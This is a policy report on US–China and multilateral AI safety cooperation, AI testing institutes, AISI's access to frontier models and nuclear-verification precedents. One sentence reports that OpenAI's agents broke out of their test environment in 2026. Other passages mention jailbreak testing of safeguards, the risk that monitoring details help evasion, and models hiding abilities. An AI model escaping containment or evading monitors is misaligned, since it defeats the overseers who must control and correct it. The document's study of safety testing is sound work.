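Better detection would make an agreement easier to accept, because a state could prove that it was keeping its promises without revealing its models. The most useful advance would be a way to confirm what a large group of chips is computing, not just that the chips are in use. This would remove one reason to refuse an agreement, though a government that wanted to win the AI race would still have others.

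Finally, to give up control of their own programmes, the two leading states would need to fear something more than they fear each other. A serious accident that harmed both countries, and that neither could blame on the other, might create that fear. Hiroshima frightened governments enough to make them discuss ideas they would normally have dismissed, but the chance to agree on those ideas had passed within about a year and a half.

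## Which safety research can be shared without giving away capabilities or secrets

A government that keeps control of its labs may still share some safety research, even with a rival. In the early 1960s, American officials told the Soviet Union how to prevent unauthorized nuclear detonations. Whether a shared agency could help states share AI safety research too depends on what else they would reveal by sharing it.

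In April 2025 Bucknall and colleagues rated four areas of safety research for four kinds of risk, focusing mainly on the United States and China. Universities and companies already had official guidance on working with foreign partners, such as advice to check their military links, but little of it dealt with particular technologies.

### How safety research can make a model more useful

Reinforcement learning from human feedback shows how hard it can be to keep safety and capability apart. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017 as a way to teach AI systems goals that nobody could write down as a formula. People compare a model's attempts at a task, and researchers use these comparisons to train a second model to predict which attempts people will prefer. They then train the first model to get high scores from the second.

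In 2022 OpenAI used the method on GPT-3 to make it follow instructions and give fewer false or offensive answers. Human judges preferred a 1.3-billion-weight model trained this way to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights. OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT later that year.

The small model was better than the large one at doing what people asked, although it contained no more knowledge. That improvement helped turn a research system into a product. Bucknall and colleagues count this kind of gain among the risks, because a rival can benefit from a model that is easier to release as well as from one that is more capable. If OpenAI had developed the method with a Chinese lab, the lab would have learned how to make a chatbot that people wanted to use. But OpenAI published the method, so Chinese companies could read about it anyway.

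### Four risks in four areas

A joint project might advance AI everywhere, including its dangerous abilities. A government could object because it wants those abilities for itself or wants nobody to have them. The project might also help one partner catch up, which worries the leading state most.

Some safety work involves secrets from outside AI. To estimate how much damage an AI hacker could do to a country's networks, researchers need to know where those networks are weak. A partner acting in bad faith could also misuse its access, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret way around the controls) in software both sides rely on.

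Bucknall and colleagues examined how these risks apply to verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. By verification they mean confirming a claim, as when a developer names a dataset that a model learned from and an inspector confirms it. An inspector who instead asks what data the model learned from is making an assessment. Protocols are written procedures and standards, infrastructure is the computers and software that researchers use, and evaluations are ways of testing models.

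| Area and example | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a bad actor an opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification, such as checking how much computing a training run used | Minimal: it confirms facts about a model without improving it | Minimal: partners can agree beforehand which facts to check | Minimal to moderate: designers may need details of chips or data centres | Minimal to moderate: a partner could build in a way to fake compliance |
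| Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident | Minimal: they record what experts already know | Minimal: partners can stick to knowledge they share | Minimal: partners can leave out security matters | Minimal: nobody handles a model, though states may push rules that favour them |
| Infrastructure, such as a shared computing cluster | Minimal to moderate: it can also serve capability research | Minimal to moderate: a rival could use it for its own models, but partners might notice | Moderate: building it may reveal how national systems work | Moderate: partners could misuse chips or tamper with software |
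| Evaluations, such as testing whether a model can help make a weapon | Minimal to moderate: ways of getting more out of a model may spread | Minimal to moderate: a rival may learn those techniques | Moderate: the tests may contain knowledge of weapons or hacking | Minimal to moderate: joint tests may give a rival access to a model |

These ratings are expert judgement, and nobody has measured the risks. The 22 authors reasoned from examples and earlier research. They did not count leaks from past projects or set a numerical threshold between "minimal" and "moderate". None of them listed a Chinese institution as an affiliation, and a Chinese panel might have been more worried about some risks, such as foreign engineers studying the hardware in China's data centres.

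The table also leaves out interpretability and most research on training models to behave as intended, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known example of safety research that also advanced capabilities. Bucknall and colleagues did not claim that their list was complete, but an agency that used it to choose projects would have no guidance on some of the research it would most want to do.

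### Nuclear locks

A permissive action link is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. In 1960 some American bombs were on allied aircraft in Europe, with little more than an American sentry to stop an allied crew from using one. President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe in June 1962. The early devices were simple, and nobody could arm the bomb without the right code.

American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks too, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have destroyed an American city. Bucknall and colleagues report that the United States shared the basic designs. John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, also described the locks at a conference in Michigan in December 1962.

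Sharing was possible because the idea was useful by itself and revealed little. Once Soviet engineers knew that such a lock could work, they could design one for their own bombs without either side showing the other a warhead. Later American locks were more complicated and sat deeper inside the weapon, so they were harder to explain without explaining the weapon too.

Hatz discusses work by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who compared this case with later American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with Russia and China, some of which failed. Ding found that sharing complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

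A simple AI rule, such as keeping people in charge of nuclear launches, can spread as easily as the idea of the early locks. A method for detecting whether a model is hiding its abilities may be more like the later locks. Another lab could read a description of the method but might need help from its developers, who might need to see that lab's model.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1988 American and Soviet scientists went much further and measured each other's nuclear explosions. In 1974 their governments had signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. But according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, they had to agree on how to check compliance before they could ratify it.

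Seismologists could estimate the size of a nuclear test from abroad, but the strength of the tremor depends partly on the local rock. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, called the seismic estimates too inaccurate for checking compliance. The American government preferred a method called CORRTEX, in which technicians put a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and how fast the cable shortens shows how powerful the explosion was. The Americans would have to work at the Soviet test site to use this method.

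In 1987, specialists from American and Soviet weapons laboratories went to Geneva to help the diplomats, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. The two governments decided to try out the competing methods on real explosions. Both teams measured an American test in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and a Soviet test near Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, on 14 September. In a statement on the day of the first test, President Reagan made clear that he hoped to persuade the Soviet Union to accept CORRTEX (Reagan Library, 1988).

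The seismic method, which the Americans distrusted, also did well. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom used seismic waves alone to estimate the Soviet explosion at 113 kilotons, very close to the on-site measurements. They calculated a roughly two-in-three chance that the true figure was between 88 and 145 kilotons. Both countries ratified the treaty in 1990.

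The scientists could answer their narrow question without knowing how the other side's bomb worked. Each government also got the same access it gave. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the most important result was that the two sides' physicists had got to know each other.

But the politics were unusually favourable. Mikhail Gorbachev had been improving relations with the United States since 1985. Both countries had said since 1976 that they would respect the 150-kiloton limit, so the experiment helped them confirm a promise they had already made. A limit on training frontier models would require the United States and China to give up much more, so a successful experiment might do less to persuade them.

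### What American and Chinese researchers already share

Chinese and American scientists wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in a decade, more than scientists from any other pair of countries, according to The National's *Chart of the week* (2025). In AI safety, Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook the United Kingdom in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American researchers. Most American safety papers still had no foreign author. The figures leave out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete.

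More recent counts cover AI as a whole. WIRED magazine found that 141 of 5,290 papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, came from collaborations between American and Chinese labs, according to Ben's Bites' *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS*. In 2024, the figure was 134 out of 4,497. The number of joint papers rose slightly while their share fell from 3.0 to 2.7 per cent, a change too small to prove much.

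Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 1.4 million publications and concluded that international collaboration peaked between 2017 and 2021. They describe the years since 2022 as a "strategic bifurcation". None of these counts covers AI safety papers from 2025 or 2026 separately, so it is unclear whether collaboration on safety research has followed the same pattern.

China now has more safety research to share than it did in 2019. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* counts 6,772 English-language articles from 2019 to 2024 with an author at a Chinese organisation, against 11,829 for the United States. Chinese output grew by 365 per cent over the period and American output by 66 per cent.

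Scientists have also kept talking when their governments would not. Yaqi Li's *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026) describes a dialogue between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing. The dialogue has met twelve times since 2019 and produced a glossary with American and Chinese definitions of AI terms. Li thinks such work survived because private foundations paid for it and neither government had to approve it. But Li found no mechanism for getting the definitions into American technical standards.

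Co-authorship is weak evidence of what a shared agency could obtain. Academics write joint papers to publish them, but AI labs want to keep their unreleased models private, and weapons laboratories want to keep their test questions private.

### The most useful tests are often the hardest to share

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are easier to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't want states to avoid the harder areas. Their ranking compares the areas' risks but not their benefits, and a topic may be easy to share because it has little effect on what a lab does next.

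Protocols get the best ratings largely because they record existing knowledge. A shared reporting standard won't show whether a lab's next model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. To find that out, the lab needs difficult questions, experts who know the answers, and techniques for getting the model to do its best.

Some techniques for testing models can also improve their performance. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks. A tester who leaves out this instruction may underestimate a model, but developers could also use it to improve their products. A rival that learns a new technique of this kind in a joint test could do the same. A good test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants that ability a way to measure progress.

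However, the evaluations row of the table gives a single rating to very different kinds of work. Two rivals could safely work together on a test of whether a model makes up facts, and both would gain from collaborating on tests in many languages. A test of whether a model can help with nuclear weapons is much more sensitive.

States can also share parts of a sensitive test. AISI and a Singaporean foundation have each published software for running evaluations, which other countries can use with their own secret questions. States can also run the test inside a sealed computing environment, where one party supplies the model, the other supplies the questions, and only a score comes out. According to Bucknall and colleagues, early trials suggest that this can keep test data private. But both parties would have to trust the computer, and a score alone might not show why a model failed.

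Some easily shared topics matter more than their ratings suggest. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 has no public definition of an incident, and a protocol could supply one. Developers could also agree on standards for protecting model weights without revealing their own security systems. Countries have long cooperated on encryption standards while keeping their own versions of the technology.

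Work on systems for monitoring and containing AI agents may be the best safety research to share. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could evaluate these systems together with less risk than testing the models themselves. The work is relevant to a lab's next model, since OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in July 2026. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that no state benefits if a rival loses control of a superintelligent system, which is a reason to share such work. As a first step, it proposes bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety. However, a detailed account of how a monitoring system works could help someone get around it.

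Other researchers are more willing to include evaluations. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), written by scientists from several countries, lists certain "risk evaluations", verification and risk-management standards as areas where cooperation could benefit everyone. It cites Bucknall and colleagues but does not repeat their warning that evaluations are harder to share. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* keeps the same three areas.

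A 2026 Brookings proposal goes further by recommending that the US and Chinese governments work together against AI cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *How the U.S. and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks*. Both governments keep many secrets on these subjects, so the proposal gives more weight to the size of the danger than to the ease of sharing. Neither the Brookings proposal nor either Singapore document offers measurements that would settle the ranking.

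### The reply from verification research

Supporters of pooling can answer that verification research is fairly safe to share and that states will need it for any serious agreement. They don't have to show that this research improves a lab's next model. The Venice scientists' case for building such tools jointly rests on trust between rivals.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that verification encourages collaboration because every country gains when others adopt the same standard. Its examples of existing expertise include CompCert, a French compiler mathematically proven to translate code correctly into machine instructions. Nobody can yet prove anything comparable about a large language model. Bucknall and colleagues call such methods severely underdeveloped for this purpose. Methods for checking how much computing a developer has used are also at an early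 stage, so a shared agency would have plenty to work on.

Developers could design monitoring tools to reveal as little as possible. The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. An AI equivalent might report how much computing a data centre had used but nothing about the model. To guard against backdoors, the developers could publish the code and pay outsiders to find flaws.

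RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more cautious. It suggests that avoiding technical cooperation with China may be the safer choice, which would limit cooperation to subjects such as risk-management protocols and incident reporting. The ratings, which two RAND researchers helped write, came out a few months later. RAND's caution makes most sense for verification devices built into chips, because their designers may need to know how the chips work and where they are vulnerable. It is less convincing for methods that work from outside the chip or audit techniques that are already public.

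Another risk is that states will build the tools and never make the agreement. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's worldwide network of more than 330 monitoring facilities has detected North Korea's nuclear tests. The treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has never come into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it.

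## What international AI bodies have done so far, and who lets them test models

An international network already links the public bodies that test AI models for nine countries and the European Union, most of them called AI safety or security institutes. Like the test-ban monitoring stations, it works without a treaty in force. Its members have tested some models together and agreed on much of how to test. But individual institutes, above all AISI in London, hold the access to unreleased models that a shared agency would most want, and in September 2026 AISI learned how easily it could lose that access.

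### A network without powers

American officials founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The Network has no laboratory of its own and no authority over its members or any company. Members have usually met alongside a research conference or a summit, and the national institutes do the work between meetings.

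In December 2025, after talks in San Diego, the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name reflected their "evolving priorities", according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names that year. Under the new name, members can agree on how to measure a model's hacking ability without agreeing on what level is too high.

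The United Kingdom became Network Coordinator at the same time. The role lets it shape the programme and draft documents, but not give orders to other members' institutes.

### Three joint tests

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint exercise, a pilot, in November 2024. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download, on general academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether it made things up when answering questions about a text it was given. The main aim was to learn how institutes in different countries could run the same test and get comparable results.

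In early 2025, Singapore led a larger exercise to test whether a model's safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. The testers used two downloadable models and ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts designed to make the models reveal private information, help with violent or non-violent crimes, or infringe copyright, and some that used jailbreaks. Another AI model judged the answers, and people who knew the languages checked them.

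The safeguards and the reliability of the AI judge both varied with the language and the kind of harm. The judge did not always agree with the human reviewers, so an institute that relied on it alone could wrongly conclude that a model was safe because of a marking error. The testers also found that literal translation was not enough. For instance, a question about an American social security number would have to use a local equivalent to make sense in Kenya.

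Later in 2025 the Network tested AI agents. Singapore led the half of the exercise on whether agents leak sensitive information or help with fraud, and AISI led the half on cybersecurity. The institutes used tasks from public benchmarks and tested both downloadable models and models that companies keep on their own servers. They were more interested in working out how to test agents than in ranking the models, because an agent can fail a task for reasons that have little to do with its abilities, such as a badly built test environment.

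The published lists of participants for the second and third exercises do not include the United States. None of the three exercises depended on a company handing over a model before release. They are good evidence that institutes can share work on testing methods. Even an institute as small as Kenya's contributed a language that the larger ones would probably have neglected. But the exercises provide little evidence about whether the same group could test a new frontier model together.

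### Agreeing on how to test

In February 2026 the members published eight points of consensus, which appear in the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The members agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat it. Evaluators should also check their results for faults in the test, report each test separately, and explain the main findings in language a minister could follow. They should state how uncertain the results are and consider how the model behaves in other languages and cultures.

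The remaining point, elicitation, makes the most difference to a model's score. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. Suppose a model solves 30 of 100 hacking problems when a tester just pastes them in, but 55 when the tester improves the instructions and gives it better tools. Both figures are correct. A company choosing an office assistant may care about the first, while a government worried about a determined attacker needs the second. Members agreed that evaluators should choose test conditions to suit the test's purpose.

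The members could not agree on whether evaluators should start from a "risk model", an account of how the ability they are measuring could lead to real harm. Some do, but others pointed out that many useful tests measure no particular risk. The members also left open what to test first when money is short, how much to publish, how flexible a standard report should be, and how to test a whole AI system with its tools and filters.

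The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that three institutes had published answers to some of these questions by July, when the Network met in Seoul. Canada's institute argued for publishing as much as possible while withholding jailbreak details and test questions about weapons and hacking. France's advised evaluators with little money to identify which decision a test could change, start with a cheap test, and investigate further only if it finds something. Singapore's described how to build realistic tests of complete systems.

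The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also finished its first best-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The guide is for third-party evaluators, meaning people outside the company that made the model, and covers tests that a computer can mark. It explains that a "saturated" benchmark, on which every model gets full marks, cannot show which model is best. It also advises evaluators to check whether a model could have learned the questions during training, since this would inflate its score.

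Evaluators comparing two AI models should mark both by the same rules, but they need not always give both the same instructions. A prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another and make it look less capable. If an AI model does the marking, evaluators should check a sample of its marks against human judgement.

The guide leaves out most of the tests that matter for dangerous models. It does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, studies of whether a model helps people do something they could not do otherwise, or tests of how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do. It also does not cover how to interpret results. The members sensibly began with simpler tests because new evaluators are likely to run those first, but this means the Network took 20 months to agree a guide to the easiest part of the subject. The members plan to work on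 agents next.

The United States has greatly influenced the content. The February consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts, according to NIST, and the July guide builds on a draft CAISI wrote for American use. This influence probably makes it easier for the United States to stay in the Network while rejecting global regulation.

### What a lab would do differently

None of these documents gives labs new duties. The members have not set a score at which a company should delay a release, and they wrote the guide for outside evaluators rather than for labs.

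Joint work on testing could still affect labs indirectly. If most evaluators report their tests in the same way, a company will find it harder to advertise a flattering result from an easy test. The multilingual exercise gave developers specific reasons to check their safeguards in languages other than English. Neither shared reporting nor the exercise would make a company change a model it was determined to release.

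The guide would matter more if a government wrote its methods into law or made them a condition of buying a model. The European Union is closest to doing this. Companies that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to evaluate their riskiest models rigorously and, in many cases, to bring in independent evaluators. Those evaluators could use the Network's guide.

### Shared assessments and shared money

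States also review the evidence together. After the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs. Nearly a hundred experts contributed to the first full edition in January 2025, and about 30 countries, including China and the United States, nominated members of its advisory panel. A second edition followed in February 2026. The writers review published research and do not run experiments, so they don't need a lab's permission, but they can assess only what labs and researchers have made public.

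Governments advise on the report, but they do not approve it line by line as they do the summaries of climate panel reports. This lets the writers work faster and gives governments less reason to feel bound by the report's contents. When the United States did not back the second edition, work continued without it because no single government supplies anything the writers cannot replace.

States also pool money through the Alignment Project, which AISI leads. Its partners include Canada's institute, the American philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, Amazon's cloud computing business and Anthropic. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, bringing the fund to about £27 million. The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries.

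The project has avoided the worst quarrels over national control. Researchers apply for grants and keep working at their own universities, often on models that anyone can download. The companies that help pay for the work can also use the results. But the fund is small compared with what one government spends at home. The British budget of November 2026 allocated another £500 million to testing frontier AI, cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). That is more than 18 times the size of the international fund, though only part of it will pay for research.

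### The new organisation in Shanghai

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. The signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries. The 29 were probably China and the 28 nations that Asia Times counted that month as China's new AI partners.

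The organisation will have its headquarters in Shanghai and will be intergovernmental, which gives it a more formal basis than the Network. China says the organisation will promote international cooperation and the global governance of AI. These aims could include training courses for officials, common technical standards or a laboratory, and they leave open whether the organisation will ever test a model.

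If it does, it will face a version of the Network's difficulty. Most of the labs its members would want to study are Chinese, so the organisation would need permission from Beijing, its founder and host. Its members could still gain a great deal from cheap models and training, so it would be more useful to a government that wants to adopt AI than to one that wants an independent check on Chinese labs.

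### How AISI came to test American models

Unlike the Network, AISI has had regular access to frontier models before their public release. It has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies to evaluate their models, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). British law does not require companies to take part, but those that do get free testing by specialists with links to British intelligence and can tell customers that a government has examined their products.

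In late 2024 AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested two models before release, OpenAI's o1 and an improved version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They assessed the models' abilities in biology, hacking and software development. They also tried to get around Claude's safeguards and usually succeeded. The two institutes ran some tests separately and compared the results, so this was closer to a working joint laboratory than anything the full Network has done.

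AISI evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April 2026 and showed that the model could exploit computer security weaknesses. Technology secretary Liz Kendall said that many other countries then wanted to learn from AISI's work. She promised to cooperate with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, but said this should not weaken Britain's relationship with the United States. She had good reason to be careful, because AISI's reputation depended on models from American companies.

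### Six weeks in the autumn of 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and gave it only to approved partners, which did not include AISI. It was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of testing a new model. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that British officials saw signs of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. Anthropic did not tell ITPro why it had left AISI out. A Cabinet Office spokesperson replied that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before, ahead of its release.

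AISI almost certainly did not have access to Mythos 5.1. Its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee and wrote that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had the model. According to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, Anthropic's announcement limited the model to American organisations, and the company said it was working with the US government to extend access to others in the US and abroad.

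Later in September Politico reported, citing two unnamed people, that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep their newest models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. One of Politico's sources, a senior American official, said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners saw the models, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model".

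A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, but nobody confirmed it under their own name. OpenAI and Anthropic would not comment, and the White House did not immediately reply. The British government said only that AISI continued to work closely with the US government and the companies.

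Anthropic may have withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the White House request, but it has not said so, and it was already under pressure after the export order in June. It is also unclear whether AISI missed any model other than Mythos 5.1. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* treated these launches as a second loss for AISI, but only if Politico's report was right.

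The American official described the policy as a delay, not a ban. AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra could fit that policy if American testers had finished first. But a delay can have the same effect as a refusal. If a company will be ready to release a model in three weeks and the American tests take all three, a foreign institute can study the model only after the public has it.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had changed its mind and would let companies give AISI early access. Reuters relayed the story but had no immediate response from Trump's spokespeople or either company. The next day the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a speech that his government had worked with Washington "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. This was the first time during the dispute that a minister had publicly described an understanding with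 the Americans.

When Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", NDTV Profit reported. He was still very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models. He said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped by bringing ministers and technology executives together, while The Telegraph credited Narayan's own lobbying.

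### What AISI found when it had access

AISI reported its next big result on 1 December, when it said that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had both solved Zero Energy. This is AISI's hardest hacking test so far, and it simulates the computer network of a company doing secret commercial research. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the test, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in a little over five hours without human help, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

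AISI's staff had expected the test to last for months. The successful attempt used about $50 of computing at OpenAI's prices, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. AISI also saw both models carry out original security research on their own, which it had not seen before. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by warning organisations that their assessments of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date.

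AISI tested the models without the safeguards that normally block help with attacks, and the simulated company had no security staff, so the result does not show that any customer could do the same. AISI still described its findings as a minimum because it thought the models could probably do more than they had shown.

OpenAI confirmed that AISI had tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before release, so the access that Narayan announced in October worked for at least one company. It is still unclear whether Anthropic will again share its most restricted models. AISI's influence is also limited. OpenAI released the model about two weeks before AISI published its findings, and AISI could not have insisted on the stricter safeguards that OpenAI said it had added against dangerous cyber requests.

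### Passing AISI's knowledge to other countries

Most governments have no comparable access, and several have turned to Britain. Canada renewed its partnership with the United Kingdom on 13 October. The two countries' institutes will regularly exchange information on what frontier models can do and how to evaluate them, and will send sensitive reports through the Five Eyes intelligence partnership with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) commits them only to "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

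Australia has gone a little further. Its new AI Safety Institute has a memorandum with AISI that provides for staff exchanges, shared findings and joint research on measuring and managing risks, according to ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*. Two institutes can reach an agreement more easily than a dozen can agree on a charter, and close allies can share secrets they would keep from the wider Network.

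On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered AISI's expertise to other countries. He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027, which would include a promise that independent experts can check how developers manage risks. AISI is due to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in December.

In this way, AISI could become something like a shared agency, with one country paying most of the costs and others learning from its work. But Britain can share only what it is free to pass on. It can teach Canadians how to build a test like Zero Energy, but it would probably need the developer's consent for Canadian staff to help run that test on an unreleased American model, and the US government could object.

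### A legal right to test

The European Union relies less on goodwill. Its AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since August 2026. The Commission's AI Office can require a company to provide documents and, if those are not enough, can evaluate the model or appoint outside experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a "systemic risk", a danger from the most capable models that could affect the whole EU.

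| | AISI's agreements | The European Commission's power |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Company consent | EU law |
| Models covered | Whatever a company agrees to provide | General-purpose models on the EU market |
| Usual timing | Before release | After a company has put the model on the market |
| If the company refuses | AISI goes without | A fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
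| After a bad result | AISI can warn the company, ministers and the public | The Commission can require changes, restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the EU |
| If Washington forbids access | The company can simply comply | The company must disobey one government or leave the EU market |

A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion, so few labs would refuse access lightly. Unlike AISI, the Commission can also act on what it finds.

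The European power applies mainly to models that companies already offer in the EU, while AISI often sees models earlier, when its access has been most useful. A model that a company used only internally, or gave only to American organisations as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, would probably escape European evaluation. Companies can also respond to a demanding regulator by launching their best models in Europe late or not at all. That would protect Europeans from some risks of using those models, but not from an attack by someone who used them elsewhere.

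The EU can do this because it has a large market and the authority to legislate for it, while a research agency would have neither. The agency's members could pass laws requiring companies to let the agency test their models, and a group that included the EU, Britain and Japan would be expensive for a lab to ignore. The members would be using their national powers together, and the agency would supply the testers.

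### When the host government belongs to the club

Britain was coordinating the Network, to which the United States also belongs, when the White House reportedly asked American companies to hold their models back. Membership gave Britain no right to object. It recovered its access by talking to the US government directly, and the Canadian and Kenyan institutes gained nothing from this.

A shared agency might have had more leverage, because shutting it out would offend a dozen governments and an American deputy director could have argued its case in Washington. But the American official's stated worry was that partners would see powerful models before American systems were secure, and that worry grows with each government that sends staff to an agency. If American officials were willing to make Britain wait, though it is one of their closest intelligence allies, they would probably make a larger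 group wait longer. They would be very unlikely to approve early access for an agency with Chinese members.

The events of 2026 also suggest that testing by consent has some value. American companies have let a foreign government's institute, AISI, examine unreleased models for about two years, although no law required it. The dispute lasted around six weeks, and AISI received GPT-6.2 Astra in time to test it before its public release. Even in September, AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra, so American officials and companies did not keep every powerful model from it.

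Mythos 5.1 was a different kind of product, with relaxed safeguards and a short list of approved users. If host governments generally hold back such models, a shared agency will see most frontier models but miss the ones its members have most reason to fear, though one model is too few to establish a pattern. Before spending much money, members could test the host's intentions by asking it to exempt the agency's staff from export orders and to set a maximum delay for its own tests. A host that agreed could still break its promise, just as countries have withheld influenza samples from the laboratories that make vaccines possible, but the other members would have a commitment to hold it to.

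## How CERN, ELDO, ESA and ITER divided work with national programmes

AISI studies models it does not own, so a company or the US government can deny it access. A group of states would be in a stronger position if it owned what its researchers needed. European governments have built shared machines for physics and space since the 1950s while keeping their own laboratories and rocket programmes.

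CERN runs particle accelerators near Geneva. The European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO) tried to build a satellite rocket in the 1960s and failed, and the European Space Agency (ESA) later succeeded. ITER is an experimental fusion reactor that Europe, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States are building in southern France. None of these bodies had authority over its members' national programmes, but they differed greatly in how much control they had over the accelerators, rockets or reactor that their members built together.

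### What CERN's members signed

Twelve states signed CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), which confines the organisation to basic research and rules out military work. CERN must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Members pay according to their national income but have one vote each, so a few small countries can outvote a large one that pays much more. Its staff may not take instructions from any government.

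CERN's convention does little to restrict national laboratories. CERN has to cooperate with them and try not to duplicate their research, but they have no matching duty towards CERN. A member can also withhold any information whose release it thinks would harm its security. Britain had already tested an atomic bomb when it joined, and the convention did not oblige it to tell CERN about its weapons work.

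Members choose which of CERN's programmes to join and pay only for those. In *The difficult decision, taken in the 1960s, to construct a 3-400GeV proton*, Pestre (1992) considers this rule essential because it stopped one or two reluctant states from blocking a project the others wanted.

### Britain stays out and then joins

In the 1960s Europe's physicists wanted an accelerator that could bring protons to 300 gigaelectronvolts (GeV), more than ten times the energy CERN's existing machine could reach. Almost everyone assumed that it needed a new site, and nine countries offered 22 sites. Three delegates from countries without a candidate site scored them on criteria such as how flat the ground was and how suitable the area was for families. Governments attacked the scores, and according to Pestre the council noted the report without discussing it.

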